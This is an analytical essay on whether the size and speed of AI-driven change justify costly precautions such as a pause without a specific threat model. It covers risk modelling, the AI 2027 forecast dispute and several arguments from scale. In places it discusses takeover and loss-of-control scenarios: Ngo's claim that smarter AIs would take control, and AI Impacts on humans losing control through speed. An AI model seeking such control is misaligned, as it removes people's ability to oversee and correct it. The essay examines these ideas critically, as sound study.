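# Can the scale of disruption justify AI precautions without a specific threat model?

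## Two ways to argue for AI precaution

A precaution is a measure that a government or company takes against a harm before anyone has established that the harm will occur. Some precautions in artificial intelligence (AI), such as a duty to report accidents, require little sacrifice. Others, such as a pause in development, a ban or a cap on computing power, would give up large benefits or large sums of money. People argue for the second kind in two quite different ways.

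Some arguments for AI precaution describe how a disaster would happen. Such a description is a threat model, which specifies who or what would cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) mostly keeps the term for harms that an adversary intends, as in crime or terrorism. The debate about AI needs a wider definition, because there may be no attacker when an AI system acts against its makers' intentions.

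Others make the disruption argument, which includes no such description. They argue that AI brings such large and rapid change to a highly interdependent society that caution makes sense even for someone who doubts every detailed forecast.

Suppose a parliament debates a one-year delay on the release of any model more capable than today's, and two members vote for it for different reasons. The first fears that such a model could guide someone without laboratory training through making a known pathogen. This member thinks that a few people want to kill on a large scale and lack only the skill, and that they could get past the model's safeguards by patiently rewording their requests. The second member has no pathogen or other weapon in mind and argues only that schools, courts and employers have not yet adapted to the last model.

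The two members would respond differently to new evidence. The member worried about pathogens would have a reason to drop the delay if a trial showed that novices still failed at laboratory work even with the model's help, or if a less burdensome measure, such as checks on the sale of made-to-order DNA, blocked the same pathway. Neither would move the other member, whose case never rested on pathogens. A defender can call it a strength that the disruption argument doesn't depend on any one threat scenario, but it is also hard to think of a single finding that would refute the argument, which a critic can call a defect. Without a pathway, it is also unclear what the year's delay is for, or what would show that a year was enough.

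### Three levels of specificity

A generic mechanism is a middle position between a named pathway and sheer size. It is a general way in which systems fail, described without saying which actor or event would start the failure. In a cascading failure, for example, one widely used service breaks down, and the services that rely on it fail too.

| Level | What the claim contains | Example | What would count against it |
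|---|---|---|---|
| Bare scale | The size and speed of the change | AI will transform the economy within a decade | Signs that the change is small, slow or easy to absorb |
| Generic mechanism | A general way in which systems fail, without a trigger | Many firms rely on the same few models, so one fault reaches all of them at once | Signs that firms have substitutes, or time to react |
| Specific pathway | Actor, steps and conditions | A novice uses a model to make a known pathogen | A step that fails in practice, or a barrier that holds |

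Writers often move between these levels without saying so. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens with a claim about scale alone, that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It then narrates one possible future in detail. A reader can accept either the opening claim or the narrative and reject the other.

Adding detail to a pathway makes it less probable, because it leads to harm only if every step happens. One formula that Touzet and colleagues report multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 0.005, or one chance in two hundred. A catastrophe caused by AI through any route is at least as probable as one through this particular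 route, and may be far more probable if there are many routes.

Arguing from scale alone has a smaller advantage than it seems to, though, because it needs a further premise that large, fast change is dangerous. A claim of harm "by some route or other" doesn't need that premise, since it is already about harm.

### What a risk model asks for

Safety engineers set a demanding standard for the bottom row of the table. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, define risk modelling as two linked tasks. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the danger) to a harm. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. A well-formed scenario names the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the barriers that may stop them and the final harm.

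An event tree, as engineers call it, works forward from an initial event to its possible outcomes. In one example, a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The analyst then asks whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether an attack compromises critical infrastructure. Depending on the answers, the outcome ranges from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid. By assigning a probability to each answer, the analyst can calculate the probability of each outcome. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

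Few analyses get that far. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a six-level scale of risk analysis by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At level 0 the analyst has only identified a hazard, and at level 1 the analyst describes a worst case. At level 3 the analyst gives a single best estimate. At level 5 the analyst presents a family of curves that show how probable each amount of damage is and how far the experts disagree about it. The disruption argument is at or near the bottom of this scale. Every analysis starts there, but Touzet and colleagues want high-stakes decisions about AI to rest on the upper levels.

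Risk is hard to model for current AI systems. Aircraft engineers design each part and know what it does, whereas AI developers fit billions or trillions of numerical values to data and have no complete blueprint of the resulting logic. Analysts have little historical data on AI failures, and behaviour in a laboratory test gives limited assurance about behaviour elsewhere. The steps of a scenario also depend on one another. An attacker learns from failed phishing attempts, so a risk model that treats each attempt as independent will underestimate the risk. Companies mostly publish measurements of what their models can do. These are inputs to a risk model, but they don't show who would misuse a capability, against whom, or with what result. Expert judgement, which has known biases, has to fill the gaps.

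Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs more modelling and research into systems whose safety developers can prove. They follow Paté-Cornell in holding that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a harm without a coherent scenario of how it occurs. If that is right, the disruption argument cannot yield a probability of catastrophe, and its defenders must justify precaution without one. Practice in the five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, from nuclear power to finance, partly supports these defenders. All five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Such guarantees don't require an estimate of likelihood, but someone still has to describe the event to be ruled out.

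### The dispute over AI 2027

A mechanistic forecast is a prediction derived from a step-by-step model of how AI progress, or an AI catastrophe, would unfold. In *AI 2027*, a much-discussed example, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the economy within a year or two. What governments do determines whether it then kills everyone. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that he and his co-authors had seen no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through.

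AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a quantitative appendix to the story, estimated when a company would first build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, only much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of which tasks an AI can complete and how long those tasks take a person. An AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at four in five tasks that take a person an hour. METR found that this horizon doubled at a roughly steady rate, and the forecasters extended the trend to the length they thought a superhuman coder would need.

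They gave 45 per cent of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what that implies. The forecasters' central values were a horizon of 15 minutes at the start and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and the endless series has a finite sum:

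4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon is infinite. The sum doesn't include the starting horizon, so an AI that could do only a nanosecond's work in 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same day.

The critique also showed how little the data constrain the forecast. titotal drew six curves for METR's eleven data points, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring the points that did not fit. Depending on the curve, a superhuman coder would arrive in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never.

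The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding errors, and in December 2025 they published a full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They admitted a bug in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research, and agreed that many curves fit the data. After they addressed everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, the model's median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

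They kept the accelerating curve, however, and said they should have given it more weight. An AI far better than people at coding would complete every task that people can, however long, so its horizon on METR's measure would probably be infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. They also expect the skills of long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, to carry over from one long project to another, which should make later doublings easier. As for the nanosecond, anyone who assumes a weaker AI at the start should also assume a slower first doubling, which makes the forecast date later. This fix is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how hard each doubling is. In the same month the forecasters added a disclaimer to AI 2027's appendix that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Forecasters who had worked on the appendix together also disagreed,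 and Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, gave 2033 as the median of his own team, against 2028 and 2030 for two others.

titotal examined only the predicted date, not whether or how a superhuman coder would lead to catastrophe. A timeline can be badly wrong even if the threat model behind it is correct, in which case the same danger would arrive in a different year.

The forecasts have proved both too fast and too slow. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. In August the forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and they turned mainly to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Then METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making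 progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from that report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model. All of these forecasters now expect an AI in 2027 that would let a company replace its human researchers altogether, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

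Critics responded within two weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research but does not establish whether that automation leads to superintelligence, which may depend on data from outside AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, read the same report as moderate evidence that it does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with figures on real work inside AI companies and calculated that the task length at 80 per cent success in the *AI 2027* scenario was 111 times that in OpenAI's figures and 114 times that in Google's.

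This is close to what decision theorists call deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Car insurers face ordinary uncertainty, because they can use past claims to settle most arguments about the odds. The forecasters and their critics share much of their evidence but still disagree about which curve to draw and what it measures.

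### If one trusts none of the forecasts

titotal closed with advice to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that could backfire badly. The forecasters accepted the advice in their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and then pointed out how little it settles. Extreme uncertainty might mean that AI as capable as people is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years. It might also mean giving at least a little weight to the short dates that people inside the AI companies expect. Those two readings call for very different plans.

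They argue that people cannot avoid betting on the future by refusing to put numbers on it. A student who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school acts as though it were far off, and one who avoids the cost of a degree because the future is so uncertain acts as though it might be near. A government also makes a bet, whether it lets AI development continue or stops it. Distrust of the forecasts does not favour either bet, because a model that has erred in both directions gives no reason to expect the danger to be further away than it predicts.

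Someone who doesn't trust any detailed forecast of when or how AI will cause disruption may still know something about the size and speed of the change. Is that enough to justify precautions that give up large benefits, and if so, which precautions?

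## The argument from scale and speed, premise by premise

The disruption argument has no standard text. Several writers have made something like it since 2018, often in only a few lines, and they disagree about how much it establishes. Some argue only from the size of the change, while others add its speed, which gives them a reason to think a large change would also be dangerous.

### Size alone

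*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) sorts the reasons people at a 2019 AI conference gave for working on safety into six arguments, ordered roughly from most specific to most general. The last, the "argument from large impacts", is that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) will probably have a very large effect on the world, even though nobody knows how companies will build or use it. Investigating how to direct that effect could therefore prove very valuable.

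Ngo gave a weak and a strong version. In the weak one, AGI is at least as big an economic jump as the Industrial Revolution and therefore affects the long-term future. In the strong one, AGI makes humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Humans control the world because of their intelligence, so they should expect much more intelligent entities to take control unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it. Here Ngo goes well beyond scale, because he identifies who would take over and what would enable them to. In a later note, he wrote that his views had shifted and merged the strong version with three of the more specific arguments on his list, but he did not mention the weak one.

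The research group AI Impacts rebuilt the argument step by step in *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), where "x-risk" stands for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction:

1. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments.
2. It is therefore more likely than they are to affect humanity's long-term course.
3. Other things being equal, developments with larger effects on the future are more worth influencing.
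4. Other things would not be equal if AI were unusually hard to influence, but at present it looks tractable.
5. So the creation of advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

None of the argument's steps mentions harm, although its title does. The same reasoning would apply to a cure for ageing, whose impact would also be large and worth influencing. A two-line version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) adds the premise that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. AI Impacts then offers electricity production as a counterexample. It has an enormous impact compared with what would happen if it stopped, but nobody regards power companies as an existential risk for that reason.

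A defender can answer that a steady supply of electricity is not a change. That seems right to me for this example, but a defender who says so concedes that the argument was never only about size.

AI Impacts also points out that "a development" has no natural boundary. Modern science, AI and a single improvement to an algorithm could each count as one, and the more a writer includes, the bigger the impact. Size helps in dismissing trivial questions, but it is a poor guide for choosing between work on AI and work on better institutions, since both are vast and one person's contribution to either is tiny.

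Ngo did not want the field to rest on such a general claim, and he asked for more descriptions of how people would deploy AI, with accompanying threat models. He also offered a comparison, which he credits to Beth Barnes, that helps the other side. A movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s, before they existed, could have been right to worry even if its members disagreed about whether to fear deliberate use, an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability. But all four are routes to harm, so the comparison better supports concern without an agreed threat model than concern without any threat model.

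### Whether anyone could steer the change

People living through an enormous change may have no way to improve its outcome. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk given in London, Garfinkel (2018) accepted that AI would very probably be among the most transformative technologies, but denied that this alone made work on AI a good way to influence the future. It is hard to imagine how anyone early in the history of the steam engine, electricity or the wheel could have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well for people today could probably have done little about it. Garfinkel said such cases lacked leverage, meaning an outcome that could go either way and would foreseeably stay good or bad far into the future.

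Suppose, for illustration, that AI will affect the future a hundred times as much as some other development, but a given effort is a thousand times less likely to change how AI turns out. The effort would then do ten times as much good if directed at the other development. The argument therefore depends as much on AI Impacts' fourth step, that AI looks tractable, as on the claim about size. AI Impacts lists this point among its own counterarguments.

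Garfinkel addressed this objection to people who judge their work by its effects on distant generations. A precaution against a disaster in the next ten years does not have to meet that standard. The Englishman of 1780 might have helped to keep children out of the cotton mills, even though he could not have planned the twentieth century. Garfinkel was also fairly optimistic about working on AI, partly because he thought that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on its safety or governance with the very long term in mind. Still, anyone who proposes a pause has to explain how it would change the outcome and not just postpone it.

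Ngo replied that AI will develop more quickly than industry did, so fewer people will hold power during the transition, and that will make its long-term effects easier to influence. He called this a personal guess. The first inference is doubtful. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that fast development need not be concentrated, because many AI systems could grow quickly together, as the firms in an economy do. Even if one system came to dominate, people who wanted to influence it might have to pick it out in advance. Vinding adds that laws, institutions and shared values can affect many systems at once, so there might be leverage even without concentration, which would support Ngo's conclusion without relying on speed.

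### Speed as the danger

Ngo counts speed as an opportunity, whereas AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* treats it as the source of the danger. AI may change technology and society very rapidly. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them less control. Events could eventually move so fast that people have almost no part in them, and a future that people do not keep choosing will probably be bad by their standards.

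AI Impacts compares this to a car's stopping distance. A driver travelling at 30 metres a second who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before touching the brake, and better brakes would not shorten that distance. In AI policy, the reaction time is the time it takes to notice a problem, understand it and agree on a response. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries that researchers and governments will have little time to act on the first serious warnings if highly capable systems follow soon after.

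"Speed" can mean at least four things. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may appear faster than earlier technologies did, AI may speed up the invention of other things such as weapons, or society may change faster than before. A precaution against one may do nothing about another. For example, a cap on computing power could delay the next model, but it would not slow an AI that already runs a company's purchasing.

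The most serious counterargument on AI Impacts' list is that AI will also make it faster to detect and respond to risks. If events and responses both become twice as fast, people have as much control as before. The argument from scale and speed therefore holds only if change outpaces the response, and high speed alone does not establish that. AI Impacts also doubts that deliberate steering has done much to help civilisations survive, and notes that the argument would support worry about many technologies.

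Ngo and AI Impacts could both be right about speed, since a fast transition might give a few well-placed people more influence and everyone else less. A legislature would probably have less, because it is usually slower to act than most of the others involved.

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, an undated essay on the website of a writer called Lovre, has two premises. The first is that AI will probably change every aspect of life, and will bring more change in a short time than there has been since our species began. The second is that such change is hard to steer precisely, particularly when the technology is new and when powerful countries, companies, individuals and AIs have conflicting interests. The essay concludes that the result could be extremely bad for human flourishing.

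Lovre deliberately makes the conclusion as modest as possible, and finds arguments about the exact probability of doom distracting. But many things are possible, and a government cannot take costly precautions against all of them. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a critic's essay, divides the case for catastrophe into long chains of unsupported claims, which it calls bad, and short arguments from the unpredictability of powerful systems, which it calls weak. Lovre makes much the same complaint about the long chains. The critic still puts the probability of doom at 2 to 20 per cent, so someone can find the short arguments weak and still believe that the risk is substantial.

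### Flint's longer route

Flint (2021) gives the most developed version of the argument in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*. He tries to assume nothing about whether AI systems will have goals, whether there will be one or many, or whether they will improve suddenly or gradually.

Flint begins by arguing that AI deserves attention. Courts, financial markets and governments have power over the future of life on the planet, and all of them need people to function. A court could not issue a summons if nobody came to work. A Mars rover can do a few things without people, but it influences the future only through the people who study its data. AI may produce the first systems that have such power and don't need people as components. He thinks this is reason enough to look closely, but not yet to worry, much as astronomers would study an object in the solar system that looked unlike any planet,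 moon or comet.

The argument needs a further step to justify concern. People are good at improving things they can tinker with, but so far they haven't been able to tinker with human minds. Once a powerful system contains no human minds, they can improve every part of it, so its power should grow over years or decades. The people who use it will gain power quickly, at least for a while. They may later lose it to the machines, but Flint's argument doesn't depend on that. He argues from history that humanity's power has grown over thousands of years and that existential risk has grown with it, even without counting AI. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. It would go better if the teenager received this power slowly or with wise guidance.

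The argument depends most on this step, which is also the least secure. Flint admits that some rapid gains in power have reduced existential risk, and his trend over ten thousand years comes from a single history. A later comparison with particular disruptions is needed to establish whether his "default" is really a default.

Flint then asks whether the world is already managing the problem. As far as he could see in 2021, companies were introducing machine learning as fast as ordinary economic incentives led them to. If countries had built nuclear weapons at whatever rate the market set, few people would assume that humanity had carefully chosen that rate as the wisest. The match between the actual rate and the market's rate is evidence that nobody is choosing the rate. Flint does not say what the pace should be, but he concludes that humanity lacks the ability to agree on one and may need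 it.

### What a poll found

Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts tested several of these arguments on about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, 2024). Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again. Ten of the texts were arguments for AI risk. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

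In the main round, 65 per cent of participants kept their first answer, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The ten real arguments raised answers by about 1.3 percentage points on average, which is small next to an average answer of 24 per cent. "Speed" was among the three arguments that raised the probability most. "Large impacts" ranked near the bottom, roughly where Grace and Young had expected it.

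The control makes these results hard to interpret. The control text, which was about music, raised participants' probability estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and participants rated it third most compelling. One reader of the poll suggested that they may have found it compelling as an argument about music. The argument from expert opinion came last, perhaps because it mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5 per cent, lower than many participants' first answers.

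If Grace and Young divided the main round evenly, about 45 people read each text. At the overall rates, nine would have raised their answer and seven would have lowered it, so a few changes of mind could reorder the ranking. Presentation mattered too. In the first round, which printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their answer and only seven raised it. Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy". The result fits the idea that people find danger more plausible when they hear how it might come about, even in terms as general as "too fast to control". But the poll is weak evidence for that idea, and it provides none about which arguments are sound.

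### The argument in five premises

Both Garfinkel and Ngo warned that when a community's conclusion stays the same while its reasons keep changing, motivated reasoning may be at work. Someone who turns to scale only after losing faith in a detailed forecast invites that suspicion. It helps to fix the argument in one form, so that a defender cannot quietly replace a premise that fails:

1. AI will bring a very large change.
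2. The change will be fast relative to society's capacity to respond.
3. It will act on a tightly coupled system on which everyone depends.
4. Changes of this kind carry a serious risk of irreversible harm.
5. Such a risk justifies costly precautions even when nobody knows the pathway.

The second premise compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of lawmaking. If AI's abilities double every four months and a law takes two years to go from first draft to taking effect, those abilities will double six times in the meantime, a 64-fold increase. These figures are invented, but they show why legislators may be unable to keep up with a pace that engineers can handle.

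A system is tightly coupled if its parts affect each other quickly, with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Without the third premise, a large and fast change might seriously damage one industry or country but leave the others able to help.

The fourth premise does not follow from the first three. If a cheap cure for most cancers went on sale everywhere within a year, that would be a large and fast change to an interdependent world, but few people would want to delay it. Defenders of the argument need separate evidence that such changes tend to go badly and that the damage tends to last.

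| Version | Large change | Too fast for the response | Tight coupling | Serious risk of irreversible harm | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, weak version | Yes | Expects speed, but as a help | No | No | Worth investigating |
| AI Impacts on large impacts, 2021 | Yes | No | No | No | Worth trying to influence |
| AI Impacts on large impacts, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Only as a general tendency | A higher chance of large risks |
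| AI Impacts on speed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through loss of control | An existential risk |
| Lovre | Yes | Yes, hard to steer | No | Only as a possibility | Possible disaster |
| Flint | Yes, in human power | Partly, through the teenager comparison | No | Yes, from history | Worth looking for ways to intervene |

None of these writers states the third premise. Flint comes closest when he describes how many people Google's search engine depends on, but he is showing that powerful systems need people, not that failures in those systems spread. The five-premise form is stronger than any of its sources in one respect, because it gives a reason why trouble in one place would reach everyone.

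The argument also has more premises that could be false. If someone gives each of the first four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The disruption argument avoids the long chain of events in a detailed scenario, but each uncertain premise still lowers the chance that all of them are true.

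### From attention to cost

No row of the table includes the fifth premise. Ngo and AI Impacts conclude that AI deserves attention, and Flint and Lovre conclude that it deserves concern. The member of parliament went further than any of them by voting for a year's delay because schools and courts had not caught up.

Lovre says that someone who accepts the two premises but doubts every specific source of risk should want peace, the rule of law, a deep understanding of the technology, and governments and companies that can respond sanely to surprises. More speculatively, Lovre thinks people may need many AIs wiser than themselves to get through the period, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on building them.

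Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion in *Call to Vigilance* (2021), the last in his series of essays on why this may be the most important century in history. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2100 at about two in three, but he declined to issue a call to action because it was often unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. He asked readers to take whatever steps were robustly good and otherwise to prepare to act later.

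Flint is more confident that something can be done, because denying it means claiming that every possible course of action would fail, which is a very strong claim. This is a fair answer to despair, but it doesn't account for the downsides of acting. A ten-year ban that lowered the risk only slightly would count as something that can be done, and some possible actions would make matters worse.

The philosopher Richard Chappell comes closer to the fifth premise in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, which argues that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures. The 1 per cent is the chance that the technology arrives. He gives no figure for the chance that it then kills everyone, and he leaves open what form the precautions should take. One commenter replied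 that nobody can write rules for a technology that does not yet exist, short of a blanket ban on AI research, which would do too much damage. Chappell and the commenter could agree on mild precautions and still disagree strongly about a ban.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the disruption argument but stops at this point. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions may not be mature enough to use it. He thinks one can worry about AI systems turning on people without "a specific narrow story for how it happens". He nevertheless wants governments to begin with limited rules, because rules can destroy economic value, backfire, and coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. He thinks much stronger action might become justified, but only with better evidence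 of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write rules that could address it. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) takes nearly the same position, favouring narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks over broad ones against hypothetical risks, partly because broad restrictions can leave advanced AI in the hands of a few.

Amodei's conditions aren't wrong just because he runs a company that a pause would hurt. A defender of the fifth premise can reject outright the demand for evidence of imminent danger, because such evidence may come too late when change is fast. The demand for detail is harder to reject. A pause seems to need less detail than other rules do, but someone still has to decide which models it covers and when it ends.

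## What counts as a large and fast change

The disruption argument's first two premises are that AI will bring a very large change and that the change will be fast relative to society's capacity to respond. Both are comparisons, so they mean little until a writer says what the change is larger than and who would be too slow to respond to it.

### Large compared with what

The disruption argument is about adjusting to change, so it should compare the world with its own recent past. AI Impacts gives the example of electricity production, which has an enormous impact but alarms nobody. Suppose a country uses 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and its consumption grows by 1 per cent. Production makes a difference of 300 terawatt-hours compared with a world in which the power stations stop, but only 3 compared with the previous year. People have already built their lives around the 300,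 so they only have to adjust to the extra 3.

A government considering a precaution has to compare the future with the precaution to the future without it. A one-year delay only moves the total effect of AI back by a year, so using that total effect to justify the delay overstates the delay's benefit.

AI Impacts' other difficulty, that "a development" has no natural boundary, matters less if one measures what reaches an institution instead of what a technology does. A court can count the cases it receives each month without deciding whether chatbots, cheap computing or the internet caused the rise. Two ratios then give the premises some content:

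size = the change over a period ÷ the largest change the institution has absorbed in a period of that length

speed = the time the institution needs to respond ÷ the time in which its load doubles

Suppose a court's monthly cases rise by 3,000 in two years, and the largest earlier two-year rise was 1,000. The size ratio is 3, so the court has no experience of a rise this large. If its caseload doubles every 12 months and appointing a judge takes 18 months, the speed ratio is 1.5. The caseload will be 2.8 times as large by the time the new judge starts work. Both ratios can be high for a change that does no harm, as with the cheap cancer cure described earlier.

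The speed ratio also differs between institutions, so the same change can be slow for one and fast for another.

### The price of AI and the pace of AI research

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of AI has fallen faster than that of any technology they compared it with. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, they calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every 14 weeks. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could get 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of AI fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as that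 of electricity in the century to 1973. At 13-fold a year, the cost of an AI ability would fall 169-fold over the two years that a law covering it might take.

Other ways of measuring the price give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. One reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so the low price is partly a subsidy from investors. Another pointed out that using AI for real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. If so, AI has become cheap mainly for people who don't check its output and leave the checking to whoever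 receives it.

AI companies have also begun to publish figures on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, completed delegated tasks without help. In October, they completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent (results summarised in The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise.

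The 46 per cent is a success rate, not AI's share of research, because it excludes the work that researchers kept for themselves. The rate also varies greatly by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a figure closer to a share. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, weighted by the time people would need for the work. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude itself.

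Progress need not speed up as much as this activity does. OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October, an elevenfold increase. In September, an earlier OpenAI report also called *Research acceleration* had warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical rate, which fits that warning, although it concerns a different company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the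 benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Even the lowest estimate means that progress, which was already fast, has sped up.

These figures cover only AI and the companies that build it. They support the first premise, at least within that industry, but the second premise also depends on how long others take to respond, which the figures don't measure.

### An institution that could not keep up

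arXiv is a website where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), citing arXiv's figures, reports that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10 per cent a year over the first eight years and about 40 per cent a year over the last two. Monthly submissions rose by 19,794 in the last two years, more than seven times the average two-year increase over the previous eight years.

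The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, who Gault (2026) reported were struggling to keep up. From October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators needed to restrain only the few people far above it. AI tools have removed that limit. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation.

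This is a clear but mild case of an institution falling behind. Submissions took about 25 months to double. If arXiv needs a year to change its rules, its speed ratio is about 0.5, and its load grows by 40 per cent between one response and the next. arXiv had already responded in autumn 2025, when it began to require peer review for position papers and review articles (Avasthi 2026). The harder limit was volunteer hours, which didn't grow with submissions.

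Avasthi objects that arXiv has limited science to what its moderators have time to handle. A person who works with AI can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, but faces the same cap as someone who submits bulk-produced text. Her complaint applies to many precautions against speed. The cap was quick to introduce and will be easy to lift, but it delays good work along with bad because arXiv cannot tell them apart without much effort.

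### Whether organisations set the pace

The best-known argument against the second premise is that measurements of AI measure the wrong thing. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing AI methods from the steps that must follow. Companies must turn the methods into products, people must decide to use them, and firms, laws and habits must change before the use spreads widely. Benefits and risks come mainly from use. Even if invention became arbitrarily fast, society would change only as quickly as the later steps allowed, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

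Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to learn these changes by experiment.

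Where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody can know in advance.

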